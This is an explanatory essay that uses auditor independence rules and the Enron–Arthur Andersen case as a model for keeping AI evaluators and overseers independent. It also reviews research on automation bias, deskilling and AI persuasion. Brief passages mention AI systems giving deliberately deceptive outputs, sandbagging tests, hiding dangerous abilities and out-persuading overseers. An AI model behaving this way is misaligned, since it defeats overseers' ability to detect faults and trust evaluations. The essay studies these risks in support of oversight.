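# Auditor Independence Rules as a Model for Keeping AI Overseers Independent

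## What is auditor independence, and how does it apply to people who oversee AI?

Auditor independence requires the accountants who check a company's financial statements to judge them without bias and to have no ties to the company that would make an outsider doubt their judgement. Accountants and regulators have spent about a century writing rules to protect it, usually after a scandal. A newer group of people now does a similar job for artificial intelligence (AI), testing, monitoring and approving AI systems, often on terms set by the companies that build them, known as developers. An overseer is anyone whose job is to check an AI system or its developer, whether or not the developer employs them.

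### What an audit is, and why the company pays for it

US securities law requires publicly traded companies to file financial statements audited by an independent accountant. As the U.S. Supreme Court described the process in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the auditor examines the company's books and records, decides whether the statements follow accepted accounting principles, and issues an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's financial position. An unqualified opinion means that they do, a qualified opinion means that they do with a stated exception, and an adverse opinion means that they do not. An auditor who cannot reach a view, generally for lack of information, issues a disclaimer.

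Shareholders, lenders and prospective investors rely on the auditor's opinion because they cannot inspect the company's books themselves. The company pays for the audit because the law requires it to file audited statements. This is also practical, since thousands of small shareholders cannot easily band together to hire an accountant, and any one who did so alone would be paying for all the others. The company can pay once, and it gains if investors trust its accounts. Critics see a clear conflict of interest. In *Accounting's Big Lie*, for example, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight argues that auditors have strong reasons to keep corporations happy because the corporations are their clients.

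### Independence in fact and in appearance

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, rewrote its auditor independence rules in 2000. *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* relies on a distinction accountants had long made between independence in fact and independence in appearance. Independence in fact is a state of mind in which the auditor judges objectively. An auditor lacks independence in appearance if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. The SEC uses an appearance test because outsiders can rarely observe objectivity directly, so their confidence has to rest on the auditor's circumstances.

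The *Arthur Young* case was decided on the same point. The tax authorities had demanded papers in which the accounting firm Arthur Young assessed the tax reserves of a client, Amerada Hess. A lower court had protected the papers from disclosure, much as the law protects a lawyer's preparatory notes. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that protection. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a lawyer's duty is to present the client's case in the best light, whereas an auditor's ultimate allegiance is to creditors, shareholders and the investing public. Secrecy would make the auditor look like the client's advocate. On this reasoning, it is not enough for financial statements to be accurate, because "the public must also perceive them as being accurate."

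The argument applies fairly directly to AI. Someone reading a safety evaluation of a new model can't see into the evaluator's mind, just as an investor can't see into an auditor's. Both rules are meant to prevent capture, where a checker's judgement comes to serve the party being checked, which can happen without bad intent.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Texas energy company, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it declared bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting and internal audit services, which Enron called "an integrated audit". In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, roughly $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Andersen's consultants helped design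 off-the-books structures that made Enron's finances look better than they were, and its auditors then had to judge the accounting for those structures. In the autumn of 2001, Andersen decided that an accounting method it had advocated broke the rules and required Enron to correct it. The correction cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion, and Enron went bankrupt within seven weeks of disclosing the cut. A court convicted Andersen in 2002 on charges related to its handling of the Enron audit, and the firm surrendered its licences. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but the business never recovered, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* page. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors.

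### Five threats to independence

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) publishes a code of ethics that more than 130 jurisdictions adopt, use or refer to. The 2024 edition sorts the circumstances that can compromise an accountant's judgement into five categories, each of which has a counterpart in AI oversight.

Self-interest threatens an auditor's independence when a financial or other stake sways their judgement. In February 2001, Andersen estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year (Fox News, 2015), and it kept the client. For AI, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) examines reviews in which outside evaluators get deep access to a developer's infrastructure, staff and documents. Evaluators who depend on the developer for future work may have an incentive to soften their findings. Owning shares in a developer raises the same problem,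 but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that many experts on the most capable systems own equity in the companies that make them, and that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors.

Self-review means checking work one produced or helped produce. IESBA gives the example of an accountant who installs a company's financial systems and then reports on how well they operate. An AI evaluator who helped a developer write its safety tests and then certified the results would be in the same position, as would one of the developer's own engineers who built a safeguard and also signed it off.

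An accountant who lobbies for legislation on a client's behalf creates an advocacy threat, because the accountant may promote the client's position so far that their objectivity suffers. The AI counterpart is an evaluator who campaigns with a developer for a bill, then grades that developer's next model. IESBA's definition covers only bias in the client's favour, but an AI evaluator may just as easily hold strong convictions against a developer, or about AI in general. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses a proposed type of private overseer that government would license to certify developers against set safety outcomes. It treats political and ideological conflicts as harder to identify and contain than financial ones, which can be managed through disclosure and recusal. Accounting's list of threats probably needs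 to be widened to cover these conflicts in AI oversight.

Familiarity makes a checker too sympathetic to the people being checked, or too accepting of their work. One Enron director, Lord Wakeham, told Senate staff he had worried that Andersen, the company's auditor, might be too close to management. Most of the board had seen no problem, and the chairman of its audit committee considered Andersen's day-to-day involvement a significant benefit. *Embedded Assessments* raises the same concern about evaluators who develop close relationships with a developer's staff. Evaluators need access to produce a useful assessment, but that access also means spending more time in the developer's offices, where such relationships can form.

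Intimidation covers actual or perceived pressure. In March 2001, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his Enron oversight role at Enron's request. In AI, researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) traces this problem through earlier work on legal protection for evaluators. Brundage and colleagues describe similar pressure inside developers, where safety teams are pushed to narrow their tests or give premature approval to keep a release on schedule. IESBA also gives the example of an accountant who feels pressed to agree with a client because the client knows more about the matter. This example may matter more than the others, because outsiders examining a model are usually in a similar position with the developer whose engineers trained it.

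### Who plays which part

Matching the roles in an audit to those in AI oversight shows where the comparison is firm and where it is loose.

| In a financial audit | In AI oversight | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Third-party evaluator, government testing institute or licensed verification body | Close in function, with weaker powers |
| Audited firm | Developer | Close |
| Financial statements | The overseen system, and the developer's claims about its safety | Loose: the system keeps changing |
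| Audit committee | No settled counterpart | Weak |
| Investors and lenders | Users, business customers, insurers, governments and the wider public | Loose: many never chose the risk |

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests AI systems or reviews a developer's safety practices. Brundage and colleagues want these organisations to do something close to a financial audit. They would verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its systems and practices against standards, with secure access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues also point out that a sound conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because a developer can change a model or the software around it at any time. Accountants face a milder form of this problem because a set of accounts covers a fixed period.

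The audit committee is the hardest part of the auditing model to reproduce for AI. In a listed company, this committee of independent directors appoints and supervises the auditor, so that the managers under examination do not. AI evaluators usually work under individually negotiated contracts with the developer, and Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. A committee of the developer's board or a public body could take on the audit committee's role, but Enron's experience suggests that having such a body is not enough. Enron's audit committee formally reviewed Andersen's independence every year, yet none of the members interviewed had ever telephoned Andersen. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recorded that when a senator asked the committee's former chairman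 whether he had known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, he replied that such auditors "would not last very long if they did that".

The people AI overseers protect also differ from investors. Investors misled by false accounts at least chose to buy shares, but a cyberattack carried out with a badly safeguarded model could harm people who never used the model.

### Overseers inside and outside the developer

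Many of the people who check AI systems work for the developer. They test systems before release, monitor them in use and decide whether they can be released. Accountants may likewise be company employees or work in public practice. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) requires all professional accountants to be objective. Those in public practice must also be independent, in mind and in appearance, when they carry out audits and similar work.

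That seems the right standard for AI as well. An employee of the developer may judge honestly, but can hardly appear independent while drawing a salary from the company under examination. Brundage and colleagues hold that an internal audit team, even one that operates separately from the product teams, is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance on its own. But insiders can see what is going on, which outsiders often cannot. Both groups are worth protecting from capture, and for insiders the aim has to be independence in fact.

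### Depending on the developer, and depending on the system

Overseers can depend on a developer for money, jobs and access. Auditing has long had rules on fees and employment, but AI overseers are worse off than auditors when it comes to access. If management limits what the auditor of a listed company can examine, the auditor cannot issue a clean opinion, and investors will notice its absence. AI evaluators mostly lack this leverage, because developers decide who may examine their models and in what form. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a law that would require companies to share the information that verification bodies need. The law would also let those bodies report insufficient evidence as a valid finding, as auditors do when they disclaim an opinion, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information.

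Overseers can also develop tool dependence, which means relying on the system they oversee, or a close relative of it, to do part of the checking. An evaluator with 50,000 transcripts to read will want a model to sort them, and the most convenient capable model may be the one under test or its predecessor. To improve auditing, Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures where feasible, and suggest AI-written summaries of material too sensitive for a developer to share directly. If the developer's own model writes the summary, the auditor inherits its errors and omissions.

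Information dependence means relying on the overseen system or its developer for the facts behind a judgement. For example, an overseer may accept a developer's account of how it trained a model, or a system's explanation of why it took some action. Brundage and colleagues expect the worst-case risk from deliberately deceptive outputs to grow as systems become more capable. They also expect systems to become more likely to underperform in tests on purpose.

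Tool dependence and information dependence can occur separately. An evaluator who reads every transcript by hand but accepts the developer's account of the training has only information dependence. If the evaluator instead gathers new records and has the system under oversight score them, the dependence is only on tools. Removing financial ties does not remove either kind. A government institute that takes no money from developers can still use a developer's models to grade that same developer's models.

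Accountants have started to write rules on technology. IESBA's code forbids undue reliance on technology as well as on people and organisations, and it warns of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output even when human reasoning or contrary information casts doubt on it. Its examples of technology-related threats include a tool the accountant cannot explain and a tool the accountant's own firm helped to design, but not a tool built by the client, which is the case that matters most in AI oversight. IESBA's *2025 Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025) also contains revisions, effective December 2026, on using the work of outside experts.

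The Enron case has no close parallel to an overseer's dependence on the system it oversees. Auditors have always worked from their clients' records, but they have methods for testing those records, and Andersen's accountants could examine Enron's transactions directly. They had many misgivings and raised them inside the firm, but went along with the accounting anyway. Audit safeguards are mostly meant to make auditors more willing to report problems, by changing who pays the auditor, how long the auditor stays and what else the auditor may sell. An overseer whose tools share the blind spots of the system under test may be willing to report a problem but never see it. The audit model is therefore harder to apply to dependence on the system than to dependence on the developer's money.

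## How do honest auditors come to favour the companies they audit?

Andersen's accountants had misgivings about Enron but approved its accounts anyway. Economists explain failures like this by saying that auditors weigh the consequences of upsetting a client, while psychologists say that auditors sincerely believe the client's figures are acceptable, because people read evidence differently when they want a particular conclusion. The two explanations imply different rules, but both mostly assume that the auditor can see the evidence. That is less safe to assume about someone checking an AI system.

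### Finding a breach and reporting it

In 1981 the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this as one of the two most cited definitions. It has two factors:

*probability of finding and reporting a breach = probability of finding it × probability of reporting it once found*

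An auditor needs skill, effort, tools and access to records to find a breach, and independence to report it, because reporting takes a willingness to upset the client. The definition covers only missed breaches, so an auditor who constantly raised false alarms could still score well on it.

### What a client is worth to its auditor

DeAngelo also explained how money could weaken the second factor, in an argument set out by Simunic and Stein (1986) in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. An auditor's first year with a company costs more than later years because the staff have to learn how the business works. Firms competing for the contract therefore bid less than the first year will cost them, a practice known as low-balling, and expect to recover the loss from later fees. The amount by which those later fees exceed the cost of the work is called a quasi-rent, and the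 auditor earns it only while that client stays.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the first audit costs $1.5 million and each of the next four costs $1 million. The auditor can charge $1.2 million for each later audit, because any replacement would have to learn the business from scratch. Competition pushes the opening bid down to $700,000. The winner loses $800,000 in the first year and, ignoring interest, makes it back through four surpluses of $200,000. If the auditor finds a breach during the second audit, management can use the $600,000 of surpluses from the last three audits as leverage, because the auditor earns them only if it keeps the client.

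Quasi-rents can also keep an auditor honest. An audit firm caught going easy on one client may lose others, so DeAngelo treated the quasi-rents from all its clients as a "collateral bond" against cheating. On this view, large firms should be more independent than small ones. *Audit Quality* (Arruñada, 2000) builds a general theory of private quality control on the same idea, in which quality depends mainly on spreading fee income across many clients. This safeguard is harder to apply to AI oversight because only a few companies build the most capable systems, so an evaluator that specialises in them can't spread its income very far.

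Simunic and Stein doubted the theory because nobody had shown that auditing has a significant learning curve, and because they found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a breach very vague. The second objection matters more here, since a large bond gives a firm a reason to report what it finds, but it is less clear why the firm would find more. Quasi-rents may also arise without low-balling. In research covered by CPA Practice Advisor, the largest four audit firms earned large quasi-rents and smaller firms did not. Professor Ghosh, one of the researchers, attributed this to weak competition and an absence of low-balling among the big firms.

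### Do reputation and lawsuits keep auditors honest?

The accounting profession has long argued that auditors have too much to lose by compromising their independence. Antle, Griffin and colleagues (1997) made this case in *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence*, a report for the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's trade body. In 1993 the six largest firms spent $1.08 billion on judgments, settlements and legal defence, equal to 19.4% of their accounting and auditing revenue, or 11.9% after insurance. In 1992 awards and settlements came to $186,000 per partner, when the average partner earned $212,000. Antle and colleagues concluded that a firm that compromised its independence across the board would face a huge number of lawsuits and risk all its audit revenue. Philip Laskawy, a former global chairman of Ernst & Young, also argued in Knowledge at Wharton's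 *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms?* that partners would generally never approve something improper for a large fee, because their firm's reputation mattered too much.

Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, found no evidence that larger clients' fees bought them leniency. They looked at individual offices, because a client that is trivial to a global firm can be vital to the office that serves it. No client made up more than about 0.2% of a Big Five firm's audited sales, but clients averaged around 8% of an office's. Among 2,439 companies showing signs of financial distress in 1996, auditors were more likely to issue a warning about a company's survival when the company was large relative to the office's other clients. Large clients also had less room to adjust reported earnings through accounting estimates. But Reynolds and Francis assumed that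 auditors judged their smaller clients objectively, so they would not have detected a bias in favour of every paying client. Francis, who held a professorship named after KPMG, sent the paper to the SEC while the agency was considering a ban on consulting for audit clients.

Later evidence, however, suggests that a reputation for strictness puts some customers off. Quartz's *Accounting firms lose work when they hold clients accountable* describes research by Elizabeth Cowle and Stephen Rowe on 13 years of data from 358 US audit firms. Each serious flaw that a firm flagged in its clients' internal controls was associated with a 2.2% drop in the growth of its client base. The firm's revenue also grew 8% less than that of competitors that had not flagged such flaws. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, found that audit committee members, the directors who appoint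 auditors, gave about as much weight to how well an auditor communicates with them and with management as to accuracy.

Andersen was one of the six firms in the 1997 report. Its collapse supports the warning about what a firm stands to lose, but that risk didn't stop it from approving Enron's accounts. One explanation is that a firm's interests differ from those of its partners. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) points out that a partner's career can depend on a single account even when the firm's survival does not. This can't fully explain the approval, because people at the highest levels of Andersen overruled the firm's own Professional Standards Group, which had objected to Enron's accounting. The legal threat had also shrunk, because a 1995 law limited a defendant's liability in securities fraud cases to its own share of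 the blame. Previously, one defendant could owe the entire loss. The litigation costs that Antle and colleagues reported all predate the law.

### Bias without bad intent

In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, a submission to the SEC in 2000, Bazerman and Lowenstein argued that most biased auditors don't know they are biased. People with a stake in a conclusion give too much weight to evidence that supports it and discount the rest, and they still believe they are fair even when shown research on the bias. Because penalties work on people who know they are doing wrong, Bazerman and Lowenstein urged the SEC to remove the conflicts of interest instead of relying on better training or stronger sanctions.

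Moore, Tetlock and colleagues developed this into a theory they call moral seduction, in which pressure builds so gradually that a professional never notices it. They describe an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice pass one year. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean questioning the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves something that clearly breaks the rules, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, auditor and client are working together on a cover-up. At each step, speaking up brings a certain and immediate loss, while staying quiet brings only a chance of a worse one later, and people facing that choice tend to gamble on staying quiet.

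The same thing could happen in AI testing. An evaluator might accept an ambiguous result for one model. If its successor does slightly worse, the evaluator can call the successor comparable to a model already in use, without having to revisit the first decision.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues don't expect disclosure to help much either. In some experiments they cite, advisers became more willing to give biased advice once the recipient knew about the conflict of interest. In others, people could not fully discount advice they knew was biased. Accountability can increase bias if auditors answer to a client or boss whose preferences are obvious, because people find reasons for what their audience wants to hear. It helps more when auditors answer to someone they respect and whose views they can't easily guess. That is a reason to have AI overseers answer to a reviewer with no known position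 on whether the model should be released.

A theory of unconscious bias is hard to test against real scandals because almost any case file fits it. Its supporters discount auditors' assurances that they are honest, and they don't expect an incriminating memo, since an auditor who means no harm has no reason to write one. Experiments can separate the explanations better because the experimenter decides who works for whom and who gains from a biased answer.

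### Three experiments on taking sides

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment with 139 auditors at one of the four largest firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a sporting-goods chain sold lifetime memberships and counted all the money as income in the first year. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

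The difference is modest, and both groups rejected most of the accounting. But the client was imaginary, and nobody had to justify an answer to it. The participants also had reason to be careful, because all of them had recently moved from Andersen and had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias". Some had to work out their own figures before judging the company's, but this made no significant difference. That is some evidence against a remedy Moore, Tetlock and colleagues had proposed in 2006, to have auditors make their own assessments instead of approving the client's.

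The second experiment tested the effect of money. It had 112 paid participants, recruited through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. In each group of four, a buyer and a seller, each advised by an agent, negotiated over a fictional company. The agents then gave the experimenters a private valuation and earned a bonus if it came close to the $14 million set by a panel of professors. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, although both had read the same documents and now had a reason to be accurate. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

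Some agents received a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains, and others the hope of future business from the client. The type of pay had no significant effect on the private valuations. This is only weak evidence against an explanation based on fees, because the study could easily have missed a real effect of pay. Its 56 agents were divided among two roles and three pay schemes, or about nine for each combination, and only a few dollars were at stake. The effect of taking a side was large enough to detect even in a study this small.

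In the third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received a flat fee. Some never met their client, some sat beside the client and exchanged paperwork, and some first spent a few minutes chatting about things like home towns and hobbies. Sellers' agents still gave higher valuations than buyers' agents, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million, and getting to know the client made no significant difference. The agents were also overconfident, as 57% of them bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors', and only 25% were right.

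These results apply best to people who argue for something and then have to judge it, because the agents in the second and third experiments were advocates first. An auditor who also sells consulting is in that position, as is an engineer who spends months defending a model's release and then signs its safety review. The results apply less well to an evaluator who has never been an advocate. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman acknowledge that none of the participants could be sued or lose a licence, so the experiments don't show whether legal liability would have reduced the bias. A small reward for accuracy did not remove it.

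### Capture through information and culture

A company can also influence a checker by controlling what the checker knows. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argues that companies can gain control over a regulator's decisions by flooding it with technical material, which she calls information capture. The regulator has to work through all of it, and public-interest groups with smaller budgets drop out because they can't keep up. AI may make this easier, since a developer's model can produce a thousand pages of documentation in an afternoon.

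Financial auditors depend on their clients for information too. Antle and colleagues observe that auditors learn about a client most efficiently from its management, and that by far the cheapest way to audit is to sample records from systems that management supervises. They offer this as an example of interests that auditors and managers share, but it also describes information dependence. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine industries and treats this dependence as a perennial problem for auditors, including those who check AI.

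Public bodies that take no fees from the companies they check can have the same trouble. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, when assessing medical devices that use AI, largely deferred to the companies' own benchmarks, which rested on limited historical data. The US standards institute NIST tested facial recognition products regularly for years without measuring whether they worked equally well for different groups. When it measured this in 2019, it found that some products were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Nobody needed to pressure NIST to hide the disparity in earlier years, because NIST hadn't measured it.

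James Kwak, another legal scholar, used the term cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) to describe how regulators come to share an industry's view of the world. He argued that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status and people in their social circles. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues similarly argue that people form group loyalties on very slight grounds, and that the movement of staff between an auditor and its client quickly builds a common identity. AI evaluators and developers often recruit from the same small pool of specialists, so an evaluator may be checking the work of former colleagues and possible future employers.

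Companies can also influence the people who write the rules. When the SEC proposed limits on auditors' consulting work in 2000, the accounting industry persuaded 46 members of Congress to question the plan, and the SEC settled for a weaker rule. Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, sent the SEC a letter supporting Andersen's role as both auditor and consultant. According to Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, David Duncan, Andersen's lead audit partner at Enron, wrote it.

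For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts about how AI companies influence policy. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, in 15 interviews, followed by advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. Nine described companies managing the information that policymakers receive, and seven described cultural capture through status. These counts reflect what the experts worry about and don't measure how much influence companies have.

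### Why willingness to report is not enough

DeAngelo's two factors make it possible to compare these problems. The numbers below are invented.

| Overseer | Chance of finding a breach | Chance of reporting it once found | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the AI, fairly willing to report | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Works without the AI, always reports | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Depends on the AI, fairly willing to report | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
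| Depends on the AI, always reports | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

In this example, dependence on the AI halves the chance of finding a breach. The overseer might use the AI to sort the AI's own transcripts, and it might pass over the ones that matter. Perfect independence then raises the chance that a breach is found and reported only from 0.27 to 0.30, far below the 0.54 of an overseer who works without the AI and sometimes keeps quiet. Rules that protect reporting help less as detection gets worse, since making the overseer perfectly willing to report adds 0.03 here but 0.06 for the one who works without the AI.

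Most auditor independence rules protect reporting, but tool dependence and information dependence mainly damage detection. Experiments on people who work with AI give a better idea of how large that damage might be than a made-up figure of 0.3 does.

The two factors overlap in practice. An auditor who unconsciously wants a clean result may look less closely, or may see a breach and classify it as acceptable, so removing a conflict of interest can improve detection as well. Removing the conflict can't, however, supply records that the developer has withheld or correct a blind spot in a borrowed tool.

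Adding overseers doesn't necessarily solve this either. If two evaluators each have a 0.3 chance of finding a breach, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one finds it is 0.51. If both use the same model and always miss the same breaches, the chance stays at 0.3.

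## Does relying on an AI system change the judgement of the people who check it?

The last example assumed that relying on an AI halves an overseer's chance of finding a breach. Researchers have measured several ways AI can change people's judgement, though mostly in people with other jobs. The closest evidence comes from people checking an AI's work, such as programmers supervising a coding agent and paid raters checking sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Results from doctors, military cadets and survey volunteers have to be extrapolated to AI evaluators and a developer's safety staff.

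### Accepting an AI's mistakes

IESBA's code already warns accountants about automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias can lead people to act on a system's wrong advice or to overlook problems that the system failed to flag. Overlooking unflagged problems is probably the greater danger for an overseer who has an AI sort transcripts, but the experiments on doctors and cadets measured the effects of wrong advice.

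In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half received sound recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average accuracy scores of 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Neither group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Part of the gap may reflect the loss of useful help in three cases.

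*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a second trial, which tested a remedy. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with errors in three. Some also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average of three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They saw both cues together, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the traffic-light rating.

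Other groups deferred much less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Participants first made their own identification, then saw AI advice and could change their answer. The public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. An AI overseer who distrusts every tool will also miss faults that a good tool would have found.

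Expertise and motivation may partly explain why findings on automation bias vary. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias gave experts tasks suited to their field, and three other studies with experts and realistic tasks found only weak bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. Participants who thought well of AI also corrected fewer.

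AI evaluators are usually experts with a reason to care about the answer, so the figures for online workers probably overstate the evaluators' bias. But the Pakistani physicians were experts too, and they had been trained to expect mistakes. Expertise also helps less when the material is hard to verify, and the output of advanced models is increasingly hard to verify.

### Supervising an agent that seems to have finished

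AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, and the person in charge often sees only the finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes introduced a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes introduced a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. They missed them because they ran generic checks, never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, or misread the evidence they had.

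In interviews with 12 regular AI users, several said they checked less once the AI had done well a few times, and some noticed the lapse only after something went wrong. One described reading little of an agent's work "unless it is not working". That habit saves time on ordinary software, where faults are usually obvious. It works poorly for safety testing, because a model that hides a dangerous ability or underperforms on purpose produces a result that looks fine.

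Experienced developers use similar shortcuts at work. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), they treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These developers oversee AI agents in their actual work, but they have no duty to be independent and usually want the agent to succeed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds little research on oversight in real working conditions, because most studies are either conceptual or use artificial checking tasks.

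A better display of an agent's work doesn't necessarily make the people checking it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the usual long list of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change, so their confidence would have been a poor reason to choose the new interface.

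### Does skill fade when an AI does the looking?

An overseer who lets a model do the searching may become worse at searching without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use AI to highlight possible growths on live video of the bowel. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study of four Polish centres that Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared their unaided examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI with those in the three months after.

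The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). They detected advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at about the same rate as before.

Zhou points out that the study was observational, that the two groups of patients differed, and that it did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The later group contained more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised detection slightly rather than lowered it. But a change in inspection time, or in which patients were examined without AI, could still explain the fall.

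A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
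|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but their apparent gain afterwards disappears once the analysis adjusts for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. The two studies also tested different conditions, because the doctors in Norway no longer had the AI in the last phase, while the Polish doctors still used it on other patients and may have grown used to its help.

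*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish colonoscopy study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring. Skill loss is therefore a plausible risk for AI overseers, but the evidence comes from medicine and is weak and conflicting. The risk would matter most when an evaluator stopped trusting a tool and had to go back to reading transcripts unaided.

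### Can a model talk its overseer round?

An overseer who questions a model about its own behaviour is also exposed to the model's arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash bonuses.

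The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models moved opinion by 5.9 points more than 19 professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by about 7 pence.

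Most of the models' advantage seems to come from volume. They replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters coached with its help. The slower AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to whether it had. Wagner describes much the same problem among regulators overwhelmed with technical material, though a chatbot can overwhelm someone in 14 minutes.

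Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. This fading may not help much in oversight, because an evaluator who signs off on a model today decides before the effect wears off.

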